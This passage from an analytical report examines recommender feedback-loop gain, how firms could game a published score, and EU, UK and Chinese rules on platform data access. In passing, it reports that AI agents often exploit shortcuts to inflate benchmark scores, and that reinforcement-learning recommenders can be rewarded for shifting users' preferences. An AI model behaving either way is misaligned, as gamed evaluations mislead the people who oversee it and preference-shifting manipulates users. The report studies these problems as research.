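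Other ways of ranking influence have similar problems. The performative power that Hardt and colleagues define depends on what the analyst chooses to measure, and the dataset scores from Sinha and colleagues can't separate feedback from shared tastes.

### Influence isn't harm

A strong loop can be good for users. If a music service detects that someone enjoys jazz, plays more of it and gets better at choosing it, the gain for jazz may be high and the listener may be delighted. The feature loop in the simulation by Pagan and colleagues corrected the system's errors about one group of users. A ranking by gain would group both loops with one that kept recommending gambling videos to a gambler.

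A system with no loop can also do a lot of harm. Platform C has a gain of zero, and so does a front page that editors arrange without looking at readers' clicks. Either could promote a false medical claim to 100 million people, but an auditor who ranked systems by loop strength would examine both last.

Estimating harm from influence requires a judgement about how harmful each extra minute is. In the three-system example, B adds about 14 times as many minutes as A. If the promoted videos on A were more than 14 times as harmful per minute as B's, A would do more harm in total despite having a hundredth of the users. Nobody can determine the relative harm per minute from g or any other measurement of the loop.

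The objection that content matters more than loop strength is therefore correct about harm in general. But the gain, g, is still useful for estimating how much harm will follow if something bad does get into the recommendations. If the cause persists, an auditor would multiply the harm of the first shift by 1/(1 − g). The auditor would use the half-life to estimate how long the effect will last after the cause is removed.

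A loop that amplifies whatever enters it also differs from a system that selects for changes in users. Chan and colleagues note that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, which can optimise for long-term results and so can reward a system for shifting users' preferences. Two recommenders could have the same gain and permissions even if only one had this incentive, so an auditor would also need to know the training objective. Chan and colleagues regard measuring such effects in real systems as an open problem.

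### What firms might do about a published score

A firm that wanted a better score could change how it updates its model without changing where its users end up. Suppose that full retraining would give

next score = a + 0.3 × current score

but the engineers smooth the changes by averaging each new score with the old one. Then

next score = 0.5a + 0.65 × current score

Both rules settle at a/0.7. If the firm stopped smoothing, its published gain would fall from 0.65 to 0.3, but its viewers would still reach the same point, only sooner. An auditor who put 0.65 into the usual multiplier would get 2.9 instead of the true 1.4, because smoothing also weakens the outside influence, a. The remedy is to hold a change in place until viewing settles, then report the final shift along with the per-cycle gain.

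A firm could also move the loop outside the part that auditors test. It might stop training on clicks but have a manager raise the weights of the most-clicked topics by hand every month. The model's measured gain would be zero, but the feedback would continue through the manager. The firm could instead replace learning with a stronger fixed promotion. If platform A's first shift rose from 2 minutes to 12 and its gain fell from 0.8 to 0, it would drop to the bottom of the ranking even though its long-run effect per user rose from 10 minutes to 12.

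A firm could also manipulate its ranking by offering the topics with the weakest loops for testing. Auditors could prevent this by drawing topics at random after the firm has finalised its system for the test. AI developers already face a similar problem with benchmarks. In describing a project to improve the testing of agents, Lassiter and Bent note that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their scores and that evaluations seldom detect or penalise this.

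Some changes made in response to a ranking would really reduce a system's influence. The training penalty discussed earlier, which lowered a gain from 0.9 to 0.6, reduces the final shift that a push produces. If systems were ranked by final shift, a firm would get credit for adding the penalty but not for removing the smoothing.

### A profile instead of a rank

A more useful report would list each quantity separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do this for agents, with profiles that grade autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality individually. The profile below is a proposal based on the analysis above, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. It describes the same three invented platforms, with invented error ranges, retraining schedules and survey results. For simplicity, it treats the first shift as exact.

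| Entry | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 10 million | 1 billion | 100 million |
| First shift per user, minutes a day | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Gain, 95% range | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Retraining | Weekly | Daily | Weekly |
| Time for a disturbance to halve | 2 to 14 weeks | Under a day | Under a week |
| Long-run shift per user, minutes a day | 5.7 to 40 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 5.5 to 6.7 |
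| Long-run shift for all users, million minutes a day | 57 to 400 | 1,250 to 1,667 | 545 to 667 |
| Routes covered by the test | Viewing history and retraining | Viewing history only | Viewing history and retraining |
| Users who want to keep the change | 80% | 40% | 55% |

The order by total minutes holds across these ranges, but the order per user doesn't because A and C overlap. A single rank would hide this difference. It would also hide that B's measured gain may be too low, since the test left out retraining, and that B's users were the least happy with the change.

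The ranges would often be too wide to separate similar platforms. Suppose two platforms have estimated gains of 0.85 and 0.80, each with a standard error of 0.05. Without other evidence, there is about a one-in-four chance that the true order is reversed. For a difference of 0.05 to pass the usual 95% test, each standard error would have to fall to about 0.018. Each platform would then need nearly 770 models in the earlier design, which trained 100 separate models to include effects through shared weights.

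Two more entries would be worth adding for a real platform. The first is how the shift varies between users, which an average hides. The second is the final shift measured after the platform has kept a change in place for months, alongside the shift predicted from the gain. A large gap between the measured and predicted shifts would suggest that the short test missed part of the loop.

A regulator concerned with total viewing time could start with B without learning more about A's loop, but a regulator concerned with the most affected individuals couldn't yet choose between A and C. To decide, it could ask A to keep the promotion running for a random group of users and measure how much they were watching six months later.

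## Who could require or check such a measurement?

Platform A is unlikely to run a six-month promotion test for a regulator unless the law requires it. EU, British and Chinese rules give some regulators, auditors and researchers a right to records they could use to estimate part of the loop gain, though the rules don't mention loop gain itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the EU's law on online platforms, provides the broadest set of these rights.

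### What the largest platforms must do

The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, puts their number at about 25 in September 2026. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) notes that the Commission had added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August. The number of users is a reasonable guide to a platform's total influence. But of the three invented platforms, A has the strongest loop and only 10 million users, so these rules would not apply to it even if all its users lived in the EU.

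At least once a year, each of these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" its service creates, including risks to elections, minors and mental well-being, and consider how the design of its recommender affects them. The platform must then reduce those risks and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. It must also explain its algorithms to regulators on request. The Act largely lets the platform choose what to measure, so a company can describe its recommender at length without estimating the strength of any link in the feedback loop.

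The platform also has to offer a version of its recommender that doesn't use profiling (predicting a person's interests from their personal data). That version can still have a feedback loop. For example, a list of the week's most-watched videos needs no profiles, but videos near the top get more views and so tend to stay there.

The option is still useful to researchers, who could pay randomly chosen volunteers to use the unprofiled feed on any of these platforms, as in the experiment on X. This would show how personalisation affects the volunteers, but not the effects that pass through the model weights shared across users.

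### Which records a researcher could get

Under Article 40(4) of the Act, "vetted" researchers can apply to a national regulator for data that a platform doesn't publish. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives examples of what they can request, which overlap with what the measurement methods need:

| Record | Among the Commission's examples? | What it would help to estimate |
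|---|---|---|
| What each user saw and did | Yes, as individual exposure and engagement histories | How people respond to what the system shows |
| Random changes to the system | Yes, as the results of A/B tests | One change's effect on exposure and viewing |
| Model versions and retraining dates | Not by name, but platforms should supply changelogs and architectural documentation | The length of a cycle |
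| Scores before and after retraining | Not by name, but "data related to content recommendations" could include them | The gain g, if the earlier scores varied at random |

These examples come from the regulation's recitals, which explain a law but don't create duties by themselves. Researchers must also show that each request is necessary and proportionate. If a platform objects that the data don't exist, the regulator has to decide whether that is true. Researchers can therefore ask for the records of an experiment a platform has already run, but they can't make the platform run a new one.

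Researchers could still learn a lot from old experiments. If a platform covered by the Act ran a campaign like the sleep reminders in Europe, a vetted researcher could request the size of the bonus and the later scores, and use them to estimate a partial gain. If the platform already shows random items to a few users, a researcher could use their responses to train a shadow model.

Other measurements would require the platform's cooperation, because only its engineers can add noise to every live score, train separate models for separate groups of users, or hold a promotion in place for six months. The Commission has more leverage than a researcher does, because it can settle a case in exchange for binding commitments. The commitments could specify the experiment, who gets the data and how the platform must report the result.

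### Access in late 2026

The route to unpublished data fully opened in October 2025, but by Weller's talk in September 2026, regulators had approved no applications. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most applications because most of the platforms have their European base in Ireland. In mid-2026, the law firm Matheson wrote in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* that the regulator had not yet used its power to demand data for researchers and had reportedly rejected one application. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these superficial. Researchers may therefore have to guess what data a platform records before applying for it.

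Even a successful application could take a long time. The regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a request, and can extend this. If the platform disputes the request and the two sides agree to mediation, arranging and completing it can take another 65 working days. Together, these periods come to about 29 weeks, not counting the time the platform and regulator spend on the objection itself. A model that retrains daily would have gone through about 200 versions by then, so the researcher would need the changelog as well as the latest data.

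X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests for public data, according to European Commission findings reported in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one research organisation access ahead of Hungary's elections. Samuel (2026) reports in *X's Data Access Remedies* that in July the Commission accepted X's promises of free access and faster vetting, but Samuel doubts that X will keep to them for long. Better access to public posts would help with many research questions, but it wouldn't show which users saw each post or what scores the model gave it.

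### The case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that comes close to addressing loop strength. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which more interaction with one kind of video leads TikTok to recommend more of the same. The Commission is concerned about repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image. In February, it had already criticised TikTok's recommender as one of several addictive features, along with infinite scroll and autoplay.

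According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok didn't adequately assess this risk and that its attempts to diversify the feed don't work well enough. The Commission also objects that the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than a user's explicit request to see less of something. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok can now respond to the evidence, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

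The Commission describes the link from a user's response to the next recommendations, which is positive in any recommender that personalises successfully. To establish a harmful loop, the Commission would also need evidence that the extra videos increase the viewing that leads to more of them, or that they make viewers feel worse. In its summary, the Commission asserts the second of these effects without estimating its size.

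One of the Commission's proposed remedies is to stop using viewing time as a signal. Suppose the gain for body-image videos is 0.6, with 0.4 coming through viewing time and 0.2 through likes. Removing viewing time would cut the multiplier from 2.5 to 1.25. But if engineers then gave likes more weight, part of the gain would return. The Commission also suggests that TikTok regularly test its algorithm, and running such a test before and after the change could show whether the remedy had worked.

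### What the published assessments measure

In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) searched the year's risk assessments and audits and traced four topics across the filings of 12 services: the EU's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI, and scams. Feedback between recommendations and training data isn't one of them. This is only weak evidence that the assessments omit it, because Scott and Jahangir picked out recurring themes rather than listing every topic, and their search tool can miss passages that use different words.

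Most of the figures they quote do not measure how strongly a recommender shapes its training data. TikTok, for example, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. That figure counts the company's own actions and would be the same whether TikTok's feedback loop was weak or strong.

The February case against TikTok is a more specific example of missing measurements. According to Mondaq's *Major Platform Hit With DSA Breach*, the Commission alleged that the company hadn't sufficiently considered how much minors used the app at night or how often users opened it. Both are much easier to measure than a loop gain because they require only ordinary usage logs.

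Auditors can challenge a platform's written claims. FTI Consulting, for example, rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking every visitor's age, and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. But auditors judge a platform against its legal duties, which don't include a target for loop gain. A platform could pass its audit without anyone having estimated its loop gain.

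### The AI Act's missing category

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a rule about feedback loops that doesn't cover most recommenders. Developers of "high-risk" systems that continue to learn after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the systems' later inputs, and deal with any such loops that remain. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to add the recommenders of very large social media platforms to the high-risk list, but the final law left them out.

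The AI Act's recitals refer to the Digital Services Act's risk rules for AI inside the largest platforms. Under them, a platform that follows those rules is presumed to have met the AI Act's corresponding duties unless significant risks emerge that the rules don't cover. A recommender can still be high-risk because of its purpose, such as targeting job advertisements. The AI Act also bans systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm.

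Parliament's version would have made it harder for platforms to ignore their feedback loops, but it wouldn't have required them to publish a gain. Firms might also have disputed whether a model that engineers retrain offline every night "continues to learn".

### China and the United Kingdom

China regulates recommendation algorithms directly. Its rules, in force since March 2022, require providers to regularly review their models, data and results, and forbid models that induce addiction or excessive spending. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that describe their interests. Services capable of shaping public opinion must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China and submit a self-assessment. Officials can inspect providers and require them to provide technical and data support.

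These powers look broad enough for the regulator to ask for a loop measurement. But unlike the EU's law, the rules give independent researchers no right to the data, so outsiders couldn't check the result.

In the UK, the Online Safety Act lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, demand data from platforms. Meta, TikTok and X challenged its demands in the High Court and lost, according to LBC's *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom*. The companies must supply figures on user activity, moderation and how many users, including children, saw content they later acted against. Those figures could help estimate the reach of harmful posts, but not how one model's scores affect the next model's.

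The British law also lets Ofcom specify a test and view the results remotely. This power is closer to what a loop measurement needs than a right to existing records is, but it seems better suited to a demonstration than to months of randomised changes for real users.

### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Platforms argued during the drafting of the EU's access rules that their data were too sensitive to entrust to researchers. Bruns records the reply that the same companies regularly sell data. But a viewing history can reveal someone's illness or sexuality even without a name attached. The European Commission therefore allows regulators to keep the data inside a secure system where approved researchers can analyse them but not take them away. A loop measurement could reveal even less if the platform ran the regression itself and released only g and its standard error, while an auditor checked the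 code and the underlying records.

Giving researchers access to individual scores, model changes and experiment plans makes trade secrets harder to protect. Spammers could also exploit such details, as Google feared with its feedback pilot. The Commission says commercial considerations may justify stricter access conditions but not an automatic refusal. However, Alaphilippe (2026) reports in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission declined to release its decision against X, partly because of companies' commercial interests. A regulator could have a platform's gain measured and keep the result private.

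The companies told the High Court that Ofcom's data would cost "millions of pounds" to collect, but the judges found that they hadn't explained well enough why the demands were so onerous. The objection would be stronger against an order to train 100 separate models. To keep costs down, a regulator could start with existing A/B tests and individual noise in the scores. It could then require separate models only where the first results were worrying or the shared weights seemed likely to matter.

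An experiment can also harm the people in it. Adding random noise to the scores of body-image videos would expose some vulnerable users to more of them. Testing travel videos instead would be safer, but their gain could be quite different. For harmful topics, engineers could lower the scores for a randomly chosen group of users, as Facebook did with borderline videos. Those users would see fewer of the videos that worried the regulator, and the experiment would give the same g as adding noise if the loop responds in proportion to both small cuts and small boosts.
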